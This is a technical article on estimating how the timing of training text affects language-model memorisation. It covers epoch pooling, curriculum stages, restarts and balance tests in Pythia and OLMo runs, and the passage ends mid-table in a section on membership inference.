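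EleutherAI tells users who want to repeat the training to check out version 1.0 of GPT-NeoX. Reading that version's loader helps, but the index arrays are better evidence because they record the order itself. Lesci has published the arrays for the deduplicated runs, along with a repackaged copy of the training data and a link to the loader that reads them.

The quickest way to check whether the loader kept the epochs separate or pooled them is to look at the array of shuffled sequence numbers. One epoch of the deduplicated Pile has about 101 million packed sequences. If the loader kept the epochs separate, the first 101 million entries are all below about 101 million, whereas if it pooled them, about half of the entries exceed that number from the beginning. The first 20 entries are nearly enough to tell, because a pooled shuffle would put all of them below 101 million only about one time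 in a million.

The document array has to be checked separately, because a loader could pool the documents and still shuffle the sequences in two blocks, and the first block would then contain repeated documents. The array's length is the same whether or not the documents are pooled. NVIDIA's *core.datasets.gpt_dataset* gives it as the number of epochs times the number of documents.

Repeated documents are more informative about whether two epochs were pooled and shuffled together or shuffled separately. If the deduplicated Pile has $N$ documents, a pooled list contains each document twice, and any two entries match with probability $1/(2N-1)$. If its documents are about as long on average as those of the standard Pile, $N$ is roughly 130 million. The first 100,000 entries form about 5 billion pairs, so they should include about 19 repeats if the epochs were pooled and none if they were shuffled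 separately.

An analyst who doubts that the arrays belong to the run can search the training text itself. Take 100 distinctive passages of 64 tokens from the first training step and look for exact matches later in the order:

| | Matches before step 98,700 | Matches after it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0 | about 45 |
| Pooled | about 50 | about 22 |

A few matches may come from duplicates that survived deduplication, and about 3 per cent of true matches will be missed because the text is split between two sequences, but neither error is large enough to make a result of 0 look like 50. Lesci's copy of the data labels each sequence with its batch and can be queried without downloading the whole dataset. Models of different sizes were trained on the data in the same order, so one check should cover all of them except the mislabelled 2.8-billion-parameter model.

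### If the copies were pooled

If the checks show a pooled shuffle, the "first epoch" that Lesci and colleagues studied would contain many repeats. By step 95,000, the model would already have seen up to about 48 per cent of the incoming texts. Like duplicates, these repeats would violate the no-anticipation assumption.

This could contribute to the weaker immediate memorisation that they measured late in the epoch. With the invented gains used earlier for duplicates, 0.20 for a first exposure and 0.05 for a repeat, the average gain at position $t$ of the pooled list is

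$$0.20\,(1-t) + 0.05\,t = 0.20 - 0.15\,t.$$

It falls from 0.20 at the start to 0.13 at step 95,000, even though how the model learns doesn't change. The real contribution may be much smaller, since a model that has mostly forgotten the first copy gains nearly as much from the second as it did from the first.

Lesci and colleagues attribute the decline to the falling learning rate, and their results can help compare that explanation with pooling. The 70-million-parameter model showed no persistent memorisation, so an earlier copy should hardly affect its scores. If its immediate gains decline by about the same proportion as those of the larger models, pooling is probably not the main reason. More directly, an analyst could split the sampled sequences by how much of their text had appeared before and re-estimate the gains using only new text.

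Like duplicates, pooling would make early text look better remembered than it would be after one exposure, because the model would have seen about 48 per cent of the texts used at step 1,000 again by step 95,000. Pooling would therefore not explain the recency effect at the end of the epoch.

A pooled shuffle would also have the advantage of leaving about 8 per cent of the deduplicated Pile, some 16 billion tokens, unused at the end of the run. That text would be a randomly chosen comparison group, which the deduplicated runs lack if the epochs were separate.

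### Traces of an earlier epoch

Kuditipudi and colleagues found that a second pass does not erase every trace of the first pass's order, so analysts cannot safely ignore the earlier exposures. They took the final checkpoints of two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo and OLMo-1.7, and correlated their log-probabilities with the order of the first epoch only.

| | OLMo | OLMo-1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Further training after the first epoch | 544 billion tokens | 2,300 billion tokens |
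| Text scored | 64 million tokens | 256 million tokens |
| p-value | below $10^{-10}$ | below $10^{-4}$ |

The second epoch's shuffle was independent of the first, so further training can weaken a correlation with the first epoch's order but cannot create one. If each scored passage had 64 tokens, the p-values in the table correspond to remaining correlations of only about 0.006 and 0.002. Timing in the first epoch still affects the final model, but far too little to predict how well the model has memorized any one text.

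The OLMo result has two possible explanations. The model might have kept a trace of when it saw each text only for texts it trained on once, with repetition erasing the trace for the rest, or the trace might have survived repetition too. Where the second epoch's order is available, testing repeated and unrepeated texts separately would distinguish between these explanations.

A smaller experiment by Kuditipudi and colleagues addresses this more directly. They trained a model with about 3 million parameters on 50,000 samples from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, for ten epochs, with a new shuffle for each epoch. They saved the model after each epoch and compared each saved model's scores with all ten orders.

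The model's scores generally correlated with the orders of the latest four or five epochs. At the end of training, the correlation was significant for many, but not all, earlier epochs. So repetition alone does not erase the effect of an earlier epoch's order, at least in a very small model with a very small dataset. The comparisons also included the orders of epochs that the model had not yet reached, which should correlate with its scores only by chance.

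A test on Pythia falls between these two in scale. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested a step-140,000 checkpoint of a deduplicated model against the order of the text used before step 70,000, and got a p-value of about $10^{-66}$ with 40,000 passages. If the epochs were separate, more than half of the training between those steps came from the second epoch.

Kuditipudi and colleagues date a sequence that occurs several times by its last step. When sequences repeat only because of another epoch, this date does not depend on content, because every text appears the same number of times in the full order. For text duplicated within the dataset, the rule would bring back the copy-count problem, so their p-values are exact only where the rule does not tend to give such text later dates. Any bias seems small, since none of the unrelated models that they tested against the Pythia orders gave a p-value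 below 0.1.

### Stopping before the first repeat

The simplest choice is to use only checkpoints from before any text repeats. If Pythia's epochs were separate, the last regular checkpoint in the first epoch is step 98,000, and the cut-off of 95,000 that Lesci and colleagues chose falls within that epoch. Every text then has at most one exposure, apart from duplicates, and all the comparisons for a single-epoch run apply unchanged. However, this choice leaves out the last third of the run, so the results don't cover the finished model.

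With a pooled shuffle, the first repeated document would arrive within about twenty steps, so keeping only the data before it would leave almost nothing. The analyst can instead choose a checkpoint at position $c$ in the pooled list and keep the texts that the run has used exactly once by then. Wherever one copy of a text falls, the other comes after the checkpoint with probability $1-c$, so the filter removes the same share of early and late text. At step 95,000 it keeps 52 per cent of the copies used so far. The filter is safe only for texts without duplicates in the dataset, because a licence with nine copies would almost never pass.

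### Conditioning on both positions

To study the finished model, the analyst can record both steps, $g_1$ and $g_2$, at which the run used a text. The potential outcome becomes $Y_c(x; g_1, g_2)$, with $g_2 = \infty$ if the run used the text only once. Shuffling each epoch separately makes $g_1$ and $g_2$ independent of each other and of content. The effect of the first exposure's timing is then the difference in outcome between texts with early and late $g_1$ but similar $g_2$.

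Here are some invented average scores at the end of a Pythia run:

| First exposure | Not repeated | Repeated near step 105,000 | Repeated near step 140,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near step 10,000 | −2.30 | −2.22 | −2.15 |
| Near step 90,000 | −2.26 | −2.20 | −2.14 |

A later first exposure adds 0.04 for text that was not repeated and 0.01 for text repeated near the end. Among repeated texts, moving the second exposure from step 105,000 to step 140,000 adds 0.065. An analyst who dated every text by its last exposure would find a larger gap of 0.135 between text last used in the first epoch, which averages −2.28, and text used near step 140,000, which averages −2.145. The analyst might mistake the whole gap for a recency effect, even though the later group also had an extra exposure.

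The first OLMo 7B is the easiest model to analyse this way, because AI2 published the order files for both of its epochs. If its loader followed the design of OLMo-core, which shuffles sequences but not documents, the same packed sequences appear in both epochs. Pythia's loader shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences, so a document's second copy has different neighbours and is cut in different places. Lesci and colleagues point out that the later part of the run can contain the same documents without containing the same sequences. The analyst then has to match short passages rather than whole sequences. For OLMo-1.7, the second-epoch order is missing, so the analyst cannot condition on a sequence's position in both epochs.

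### Analysing the final epoch

The analyst can also treat the last epoch as its own experiment, with all earlier training as background. If the epochs were separate, Pythia had already seen each text in its last 44,000 steps exactly once. Comparing early and late text in those steps gives the effect of timing for a second exposure, which may differ from the effect for a first.

The regression can include the date of the first exposure as a covariate, mainly to test whether the effect of the second exposure's timing depends on when the first one came. Separate shuffles already balance that date between early and late text. Including it won't improve precision much either, because even a correlation of 0.1, at the top of the range that Kuditipudi and colleagues found, accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance in scores.

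A text's score at step 98,000 is a much better covariate, because it captures most of what makes the text easy or hard to predict and the second shuffle cannot have affected it. By the end of the run, the model has seen a random 45 per cent of the texts a second time. We can estimate the average effect of a second exposure by comparing how much these texts and the other 55 per cent improved after step 98,000. This requires neither a validation set nor a separate parallel-trends assumption.

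With a pooled shuffle, the analysis has to account for earlier exposure. The chance that a text has already appeared rises during training, from 50 per cent near step 98,700 to 72 per cent at the end. Otherwise, later text would score better partly because more of it is on its second exposure. Separating new texts from repeated ones and making comparisons only within each group removes that difference. Among repeated texts, the analyst should also adjust for when the first copy appeared, because texts whose second copy comes later also tend to have a later first copy.

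## Handling curriculum stages and changing data mixes

Many developers change the mix of texts during training, typically by training first on a huge collection of web pages and then briefly on text they consider better or more useful. Researchers call this planned order a curriculum and each part with its own mix a stage. Even if the loader shuffles every stage perfectly, a text's position in the whole run depends on its content, because the developers chose what went into each stage.

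### One shuffle per stage

A staged run is at best several randomised experiments placed end to end. Let $S(x)$ be the stage in which the run used a packed sequence $x$, and let stage $s$ have $T_s$ steps. For a step $g$ in stage $s$,

$$P(G = g \mid X = x) = P(S = s \mid X = x) \times \frac{1}{T_s}.$$

Within a stage, the shuffle gives every text the same chance of landing at any given position. But developers choose which texts go into each stage, and they may put nearly all the school mathematics and none of the forum posts into the last one. A text's position in training is therefore independent of its content within a stage but not across stages.

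Kuditipudi and colleagues likewise note that their test still works on a run with several phases, provided the developers shuffled the data within a phase and the analyst uses only that phase's order.

### How a subject difference becomes a timing effect

Suppose that mathematics makes up 5 per cent of the first nine tenths of a run and 40 per cent of the last tenth. Out of every 1,000 texts, the first stage then has 45 mathematics texts and 855 others, and the last stage has 40 and 60. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stages have their midpoints at 0.45 and 0.95, so the mean positions are

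$$\frac{45 \times 0.45 + 40 \times 0.95}{85} = 0.69 \quad \text{for mathematics}, \qquad \frac{855 \times 0.45 + 60 \times 0.95}{915} = 0.48 \quad \text{for other text}.$$

Suppose timing has no effect, so the finished model scores every mathematics text at −1.5 per token and every other text at −2.5, regardless of when it trained on them.

| | First 90% of training | Last 10% of training |
|---|---|---|
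| Mathematics | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Other text | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Average of all texts | −2.45 | −2.10 |

The average rises by 0.35 between the stages only because the last stage has more mathematics. A regression of score on position that pools the stages has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of position:

$$\frac{1.0 \times 0.085 \times (0.685 - 0.5)}{1/12} = 0.19.$$

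Here 1.0 is the score gap between the subjects, 0.085 is the overall share of mathematics, and 0.685 is the unrounded mean position of mathematics. The analyst would conclude that moving a text from the start of training to the end raises its score by 0.19 per token. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, this slope corresponds to a correlation of 0.11, slightly above the range Kuditipudi and colleagues typically found for real timing effects. A permutation test that shuffles positions across the whole run would also give a tiny p-value, because it would treat all orders as equally likely, including those the developers had ruled out.

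Comparing documents within each stage removes the error. The analyst subtracts each stage's average score and average position before fitting the slope, or equivalently gives each stage its own intercept. In the example, the slope is then zero on average because mathematics is equally common early and late in each stage. If timing did add 0.05 over the whole run, the within-stage slope would be 0.05, while the pooled slope would be 0.24.

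Adjusting for subject is less reliable than adjusting for stage. It works in this example because all mathematics is equally easy. If the first stage instead had mathematical web pages that score −1.8 and the last had simple exercises that score −1.2, comparing only mathematical documents would still give late text a false advantage of 0.6. The analyst would need labels for every difference between the stages that affects the scores, but to compare documents within stages, they need to know only the step at which the mix changed.

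### OLMo 2's two stages

AI2 changed the data mix late in training for OLMo-0424 (also called OLMo-1.7), which it released in April 2024. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers extended that recipe for OLMo 2. In a second stage, which they call mid-training, they combined a higher-quality part of the pretraining data with academic text, encyclopedia articles, instructions and mathematics.

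For the 7-billion-parameter model, the first stage has 3.90 trillion tokens and the second has 50 billion, about 1.3 per cent of the path to a checkpoint at the end of the run. The mixes differ sharply:

| Source | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 95.2% | 47.2% |
| Code | 2.1% | 0% |
| Academic papers (peS2o) | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| arXiv papers | 0.5% | 0% |
| Mathematics | 0.6% | 20.8% |
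| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| Instructions (FLAN) | 0% | 16.6% |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 0% | 2.5% |

With these shares, mathematics has a mean position of 0.64 and everything else 0.50, so the invented example is plausible. The text labelled as mathematics also differs between the stages. In the first stage it consists of web pages, proofs and related code, while in the second about 99 per cent of it is synthetic text, such as word problems that another language model rewrote as conversations.

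The second stage also repeats text according to its quality. Its web pages come from the roughly one-fifth of the first stage's web collection that passed two automatic quality filters, and the 50-billion-token mix uses 3.23 per cent of that filtered text. The mix also includes all of the Wikipedia data again. Every Wikipedia article therefore has its last exposure in the final 1.3 per cent of the run, while more than 99 per cent of the web text has its last exposure in the first stage. As with duplicates, if we dated texts by last exposure, we would be comparing encyclopedia articles with ordinary web pages.

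The larger models repeat more data. In the first stage, the 13-billion-parameter model trains on 5 trillion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model on 6.06 trillion. If the loader drew all of these from the 3.90-trillion-token mix, the models went through it about 1.3 and 1.6 times, respectively. Within that stage, an analyst has to treat repeats as in any run with more than one epoch. For the second stage, the developers made mixes of 100 and 300 billion tokens. The smaller mix includes the mathematics and Stack Exchange data twice. The larger one includes those two sources and Wikipedia four times each, and the instructions twice.

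### Olmo 3's three stages

*Olmo 3* describes a longer curriculum:

| Stage | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens | Web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources |
| Midtraining | 100 billion | 100 billion in each of two runs | The best pretraining data, plus mathematics, code, questions and answers, instructions and reasoning traces |
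| Long-context extension | 50 billion | 100 billion | Long documents combined with midtraining data |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the last two stages make up about 1.6 and 0.8 per cent of training. Olmo 3.1, the follow-up release, adds further training to the finished base model. The developers made its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model by continuing an existing reinforcement-learning run, so the base stages stayed the same.

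The developers built the first-stage pretraining mix from a pool of 9 trillion tokens, using what they call quality-aware upsampling, which repeats text they rate more highly. The copy count therefore depends on quality, and the analyst has to adjust for this even before considering the later stages.

The larger model also offers a comparison group. Its developers planned one epoch of 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion, leaving about 430 billion tokens, or 7 per cent of the mix, unused. If the loader shuffled the whole mix, this text can serve the same purpose as the unused tenth of the standard Pile. The analyst should exclude any documents that also appear in the part used for training and, for checkpoints after pretraining, any that later stages reused.

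### A peak in the middle stage

Differences between stages are easy to misread, as a benchmark for membership inference shows. A membership-inference test uses a model's scores to predict whether the model trained on a given text. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 such tests on OLMo 2, using texts the model had and had not trained on, matched for wording and, where possible, for quality and date. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a text the model trained on gets a higher score than one it did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The best of the simple tests averaged 0.59 for pretraining text, 0.78 for mid-training text and 0.67 for text from the later instruction training.

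Shi and colleagues attribute the mid-training peak to the kind of data, not to better memory of that stage, because curated mathematics is much easier to detect than other text in the benchmark. Their mid-training figure averages only two sources, Stack Exchange and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

Their explanation is plausible, but the data cannot rule out that training stage also has an effect. GSM8K is not among the first stage's sources, so nobody knows how detectable it would be if OLMo 2 had trained on it earlier. Near-copies probably contribute too. According to Walsh and colleagues, the second stage also includes 7,924 versions of GSM8K training problems with the numbers changed, and a rewritten version of every training problem.

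Repetition also complicates the comparison between model sizes. For mid-training text, the score on the same test is 0.67, 0.76, 0.83 and 0.85 for models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues report that overall scores improve up to 13 billion parameters and then level off. But the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models used the mathematics data two or four times in each second-stage run, while the smaller two used it once. Part of the improvement between 7 and 13 billion parameters may therefore come from repetition. Size probably matters too, since the score also rises between the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models, which used the same mix.

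### The limits of stage adjustment

A within-stage comparison cannot show what would have happened if a text had appeared in another stage. OLMo 2's synthetic word problems, for example, had zero probability of appearing in the first stage. Statisticians call this a failure of positivity, the requirement that every unit has some chance of receiving each treatment under comparison. A regression can still estimate the effect of moving these problems to the start of training, but only by extrapolating from other texts or from the last 12,000 or so steps.

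A short final stage also gives a narrow range of positions. If $n$ texts spread evenly over a fraction $w$ of the run, and their scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the slope is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{12}\,\sigma}{w\sqrt{n}}.$$

In the mathematics example, with the same number of texts sampled from each stage, the standard error for the last stage is nine times that for the first, so the last stage needs 81 times as many texts to match the first stage's precision. OLMo 2's first stage is 78 times as long as its second, so the second needs about 6,000 times as many texts as the first.

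If the analyst samples texts in proportion to the length of each stage, a regression with separate intercepts gives each stage a weight proportional to $w^3$ in the combined estimate. The first stage in the example then has 99.9 per cent of the weight, so the "within-stage effect" is essentially the effect in that stage. It is better to report the stages separately.

The final stage can still be informative because the effect per step may be much larger there. Lesci and colleagues found that memorisation in Pythia faded for about 25,000 steps before it levelled off, and OLMo 2's second stage lasts about 11,900 steps. The direction of the effect is hard to predict, though, because the learning rate falls to zero during that stage and the last texts hardly change the weights.

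An analyst can make some comparisons across stages when a stage used only a sample of a source. OLMo 2's 50-billion-token mix uses half of the FLAN instructions, which are not in the first stage. If the developers drew that half at random, the half the model did not train on is an ideal comparison group, apart from tasks that recur in both halves. The mix also reuses about 5 per cent of the academic papers. If that sample was random, comparing the reused papers with the rest gives the effect of a second exposure in the final stage. The analyst should check the sampling code, because taking the first files in a folder would use the same number of tokens without making the groups comparable.

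Measuring the effect of the mix itself requires an experiment. Walsh and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint from the end of the first stage and trained it for another 50 billion tokens on each of several mixes, with the same learning-rate schedule. With the unchanged pretraining mix, the share of 200 school mathematics problems that the model solved fell from 28.5 to 27 per cent. With better-rated web pages, mathematics and instructions, it rose to 46.5 per cent. On a set of multiple-choice tests, the unchanged mix raised the score from 69.6 to 74.0, and the new mix raised it to 75.7. Someone who compared only the checkpoints before and after training on the new mix might have credited the new data with the whole 6.1-point gain on those tests, although the model gained 4.4 points without any change of data.

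### Three shuffles of the same final stage

OLMo 2's developers trained the 7-billion-parameter model three times from the same first-stage checkpoint, using the same final 50 billion tokens each time. The three runs differed only in the order of the data. The developers then averaged the weights of the three resulting models to make the final model.

These runs make it possible to compare a text with itself. Suppose that a word problem comes near the start of the second stage in run A and near the end in run B. The two models have the same history up to the end of the first stage and the same second-stage texts, so the difference between their scores on this problem owes nothing to how easy it is. Let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be a text's positions within the stage, scaled from 0 to 1. The analyst can then estimate the effect of timing, $\beta$, from

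$$Y_A(x) - Y_B(x) = \alpha + \beta\,(u_A - u_B) + \text{noise},$$

where $\alpha$ allows for one model being slightly better overall.

The gain in precision is large. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two models' scores on the same text. The difference in scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, and the difference in positions has a variance of $1/6$, twice that of a single position. The standard error is therefore

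$$\frac{\sqrt{12\,(1-\rho)}\;\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the standard error from one run. With a correlation of 0.99, it is ten times smaller. This partly makes up for the narrow range of positions in the stage.

Together, the runs also show how much a group's average score changes when different texts follow it, which a single run cannot show. With only three runs, this estimate is rough. If the run averages are normally distributed, a 95 per cent confidence interval for their standard deviation extends from about half the observed value to six times it. The runs cannot show the effect of the first stage's order, since all three share it.

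Analysts should use the three separate checkpoints rather than the averaged model, because each text has three second-stage positions in the averaged model. Averaging can also change behaviour in unexpected ways. Walsh and colleagues report that, across six mixes, the average consistently equalled or beat the best single run, but their results show that for one mix the average solved 43 per cent of the 200 mathematics problems and the best single run solved 60.5 per cent.

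The final 13- and 32-billion-parameter models are harder to analyse because each is an average of three runs on 100 billion tokens and a fourth on 300 billion. The developers of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model merged two midtraining runs before the long-context stage, so every later checkpoint depends on the data order of both runs.

If a model has no runs on reshuffled data, researchers can create them. Kuditipudi and colleagues repeat the last 1 to 10 per cent of a model's training on reshuffled data, then compare the copies with the original to test whether the model produced a given text.

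### Sorting the text by content

Stages change the mix a few times, but a curriculum can also sort every packed sequence. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters on the same 300 billion tokens of the Pile, once in random order and once in each of three sorted orders: by the age at which people typically learn the words, by word frequency, and by the variety of verbs. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model in the random and verb orders.

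Sorting the documents by a property of their language also partly sorted them by source. The random order kept the mix of sources roughly constant, while the frequency order put more code and Stack Exchange posts early, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web pages late, although nobody had designed these stages. Elgaar and Amiri therefore do not claim to have isolated the effect of linguistic difficulty.

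If a run sorts its training text by verb score, a timing analysis can't isolate the effect of timing without adjustment. Across model sizes, the verb score has an average correlation of 0.76 with the loss on a text. Position in the sorted order would therefore correlate with loss about as strongly even if timing had no effect, and late text would look badly learned. The run also has no stages within which to compare texts, because the content changes from one batch to the next.

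Sorting also changed the models. The smaller ones had noisier training updates in random order than in the sorted orders, but this difference was smaller at 410 million parameters. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-based order for a small model, it lost much of the accuracy advantage that the original order had given, so the direction of the sorting mattered as well as the grouping of similar texts. Models trained in each order went through the same broad phases but spent different amounts of time in them. A timing effect measured in a shuffled run may therefore not carry over to a sorted one, especially for small models.

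### Changes in sequence length

Some developers begin with short sequences and lengthen them later. This takes less compute and can make training more stable, but a document's position in training then depends on its length, so comparing early with late text can amount to comparing essays with books.

The first two stages of Olmo 3's training use sequences of 8,192 tokens, and the third extends the model's context to about 65,000 tokens. The third stage's long documents come mainly from a collection of scientific PDFs, which includes 22.3 million documents of more than 8,000 tokens each. In the first stage, the loader cuts a 32,000-token paper into about four sequences and can scatter them across weeks of training, while in the third stage the whole paper can fit into one sequence.

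The analyst should score a text with the context it had in each stage and not pool sequences of different lengths. Longer sequences also leave fewer independent draws. 50 billion tokens make about 6.1 million sequences of 8,192 tokens, but only about 763,000 sequences of 65,536 tokens.

### Skipped batches and restarts

AI2 fixed the contents of each stage before shuffling it, so the shuffle remained random. Between stages, the OLMo 2 developers saw that the model was weak at mathematics and chose the second-stage data partly to correct this. That is another reason not to compare scores across stages, but it does not affect comparisons within the second stage. Decisions made partway through a shuffled stage need more care if they depend on the model's performance.

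A common example is the loss spike, a sudden rise in the loss that can ruin a training run. Developers sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches around the spike, as Google did with PaLM. Whether a batch gets skipped then depends on both its content and the model's state. Walsh and colleagues found many long repetitive passages in the batches where spikes occurred. The same passage could coincide with a spike in one data order but not after a reshuffle, or in a larger model but not in a smaller one.

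Skipping a few hundred batches out of a million hardly affects the average of the remaining texts, but the skipped texts make a bad comparison group because they are unusually repetitive, not left out by chance. Also, if the developers drop 300 batches and the step counter doesn't count them, the published order is 300 steps off for all later text. An analyst who uses the uncorrected order to find the 100 batches just before a checkpoint will then score text that the model used several hundred steps earlier, or skipped text that it never used.

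OLMo 2's safeguard is easier to handle. The developers first removed documents in which a string of up to 13 tokens repeats 32 or more times. The training program also detects such repetition as it loads the data and leaves the affected sequences out of the loss, though they keep their place in the order. The rule depends only on the text, so the analyst can apply it to the whole order and drop every sequence it flags.

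Hardware failures cause a different problem. Suppose that a program saves a checkpoint at step 10,000 and crashes at step 10,700. What happens to the data depends on how it resumes:

- If it restores the loader's position, it uses the 700 batches again. The crash erased the first set of updates, so the model has still trained on each text only once.
- If the loader continues from batch 10,701, the 700 batches are missing from the model's history.
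- If the loader starts the shuffle from the beginning, the run repeats its earliest texts.

A broken power supply is unrelated to the documents' content, so texts in all three cases remain comparable once the analyst corrects the exposure record. The 700 missing batches would also make a good comparison group of texts the model did not train on. But if a malformed document caused the crash, the batch containing it is not a random sample.

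Only updates on the path that leads to a checkpoint count as exposures, so the analyst should check training logs for branches and resumptions before relying on a reconstructed order. Both occurred in the OLMo runs. The training time reported for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model includes resuming after crashes. During OLMo 2's development, the developers noticed that two implementations of one part of the loss gave different training curves, so they abandoned the branch with the custom version and trained again from the point where the two had separated.

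### Mixes that react to the model

Some training programs change the mix continuously in response to the model. Ecosyste.ms' *online-data-mixing* describes one for the Pile, built on GPT-NeoX. The program treats the choice of source as a multi-armed bandit problem, trying the different sources and adjusting their shares according to the results. Its developers report that a model trained this way reached the final performance of the next-best method in 19 per cent fewer training steps.

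An adaptive mix is harder to analyse than a fixed schedule, because the content of early texts can change the timing of later ones. Suppose that a mixer increases the share of sources with a high loss, and that essays normally make up 5 per cent of each batch. At step 1,000, some unusually difficult essays cause the mixer to raise the essay share to 8 per cent. An essay due at step 1,600 now arrives at step 1,375. If the difficult essays had come after that essay in the shuffle, it would have arrived at step 1,600 as planned. Permuting the essays would therefore change the timetable itself, so their training steps are no longer strictly exchangeable, even within one source.

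If the loader shuffled each source before training, an essay's rank among the essays is still random. The analyst can compare essays by rank, so that the 10,000th counts as later than the 5,000th, and record the actual steps separately. With millions of essays, each one has almost no influence on the mixer, so comparing documents within a source by step instead of rank may be a good approximation. Pooling documents across sources would be a poor one, because the mixer changes when each source appears based on how well the model predicts it. The analyst also needs the log of every batch, since the data files and the seed alone no longer determine the order.

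## Testing whether training position can be predicted from content

Duplicates, stages and skipped batches can make a text's place in the training order depend on its content. An analyst can test for this directly because the texts and their positions are both recorded. If the shuffle worked, nothing about a text helps predict when the run used it. The analyst can check this first with simple attributes such as source and length, then with a classifier that uses the words of the text, and finally with a placebo model that never trained on the order under test.

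None of these checks can show that the analyst has the right order, since an order file from another run would pass too.

### Comparing early and late text

The first step is to divide the run into ten equal parts and compare their texts by source, length, language, date and number of copies. A change in source or language suggests a stage boundary, or a loader that read its files one after another. A drift from older to newer text suggests that the loader kept the order of a web crawl. Differences in length or number of copies often come from the analyst's choice to position documents by their first or last exposure.

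Many web pages have no reliable date, but the latest date mentioned in the text can be used instead. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) used this method to separate older from newer Wikipedia text.

These attributes take little computation to measure, so the analyst can often check the whole order instead of a sample. If 5 per cent of Pythia's 146 million packed sequences began with a court ruling, that share would vary by chance by only about 0.005 percentage points from one tenth of the run to another, so even a small fault in the loader would be visible.

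Comparing ten parts of a run also reveals patterns that a correlation misses. If code makes up 12 per cent of the first and last quarters and 8 per cent of the middle half, its correlation with position is zero. But an analyst who compares 40 sources and languages should expect about two of them to differ by more than two standard errors even after a perfect shuffle.

### How precise the check has to be

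In a sample of $n$ sequences, the correlation between an attribute and position has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.003 for 100,000 sequences. A systematic imbalance of 0.005 would be 1.6 standard errors from zero, and a test at the 5 per cent level would miss it about two times in three. But 0.005 is well within the range of order effects that Kuditipudi and colleagues found. A sample could therefore pass the balance test, and an analyst could then report the imbalance as an effect of timing.

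The harm also depends on how closely the attribute is related to the score. If timing has no effect and only this attribute is out of balance, the false correlation is

$$r_{\text{score, position}} = r_{\text{attribute, position}} \times r_{\text{attribute, score}}.$$

With an imbalance of 0.005, an attribute correlated at 0.3 with the score produces a false effect of only 0.0015. Another model's score on the same text might be correlated at 0.95 with it, which would make the false effect almost as large as the imbalance.

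The analyst should therefore report a confidence interval for the imbalance and compare it with the effect claimed. Suppose we want the 95 per cent interval to extend no more than a fifth of the claimed correlation $r$ to either side. The sample size is then

$$n = \left(\frac{5 \times 1.96}{r}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{9.8}{r}\right)^2.$$

Kuditipudi and colleagues report that scoring a million 64-token passages with a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 75 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, so we can estimate the time needed:

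| Claimed correlation | Passages to check | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,600 | under a minute |
| 0.01 | 960,000 | 1.2 hours |
| 0.005 | 3.8 million | 4.8 hours |
| 0.001 | 96 million | 5 days |

Every random sample is slightly out of balance by chance, and the standard error of the timing estimate allows for that. The analyst can check whether an imbalance is systematic by drawing a much larger sample from the same order. A systematic imbalance will stay about the same size instead of shrinking towards zero as a chance imbalance would.

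### Predicting position from the text alone

Comparing attributes finds only the differences the analyst thought to look for, but a classifier can find others. The analyst trains it to predict from the text whether a passage came early or late in the training order, then tests it on passages it was not trained on. Testing on new passages is necessary because, with enough words to choose from, some will separate the two groups by chance.

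In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) describe a simple design for a related problem. They trained a classifier that combines 500 small decision trees on 80 per cent of the documents, tested it on the other 20 per cent, and averaged the results of five runs. The classifier uses a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs and ignores word order. It includes only words that appear in at least 5 per cent of the training documents.

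When a classifier predicts training position, the AUC measures how well it ranks late texts above early ones. If its scores are roughly normal and have a small correlation $r$ with position, the AUC for telling the two halves of the run apart is about $0.5 + 0.49r$. A correlation of 0.005 therefore gives an AUC of about 0.502, which most people would round to 0.5 and treat as a pass.

A flexible classifier may not even find an imbalance that small. Suppose that 1,000 word counts, unrelated to one another, together have a true correlation $R$ of 0.005 with position. A linear regression trained on $n$ texts has an expected held-out correlation of about

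$$\frac{R^2}{\sqrt{R^2 + 1000/n}}.$$

With 80,000 training texts this is 0.0002, because the noise in the 1,000 estimated weights is much larger than the signal. Even with 40 million texts it is only 0.0035. A classifier is good at finding large differences that nobody expected, but detecting small imbalances spread over many words requires a test that estimates fewer parameters.

The way the analyst splits the data can also make the test fail when the order was random. Das and colleagues separated two groups of books with an AUC of 0.91, but it fell to 0.80 when no author appeared in both the training and test parts. In a timing analysis, the same problem arises if the loader shuffles blocks of neighbouring sequences. A classifier could learn that a character's name goes with late text, then correctly label other passages from the same block of a novel as late, even though the block was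 placed late by chance. To avoid this, the analyst should keep all passages from a block or document on the same side of the split.

### A warning from membership inference

Research on membership inference shows how easily differences in content can pass for evidence about training. To test whether a model's scores reveal which texts it trained on, researchers need a group of texts that it did not train on. Many of them made their own, often by taking text published after the model's training data ended. Das and colleagues then tried to separate the groups with "blind" classifiers, which never consulted the model at all. On all eight datasets that they examined, these classifiers beat the best published attack. Five of the results were:

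| Dataset | Measure | Best attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
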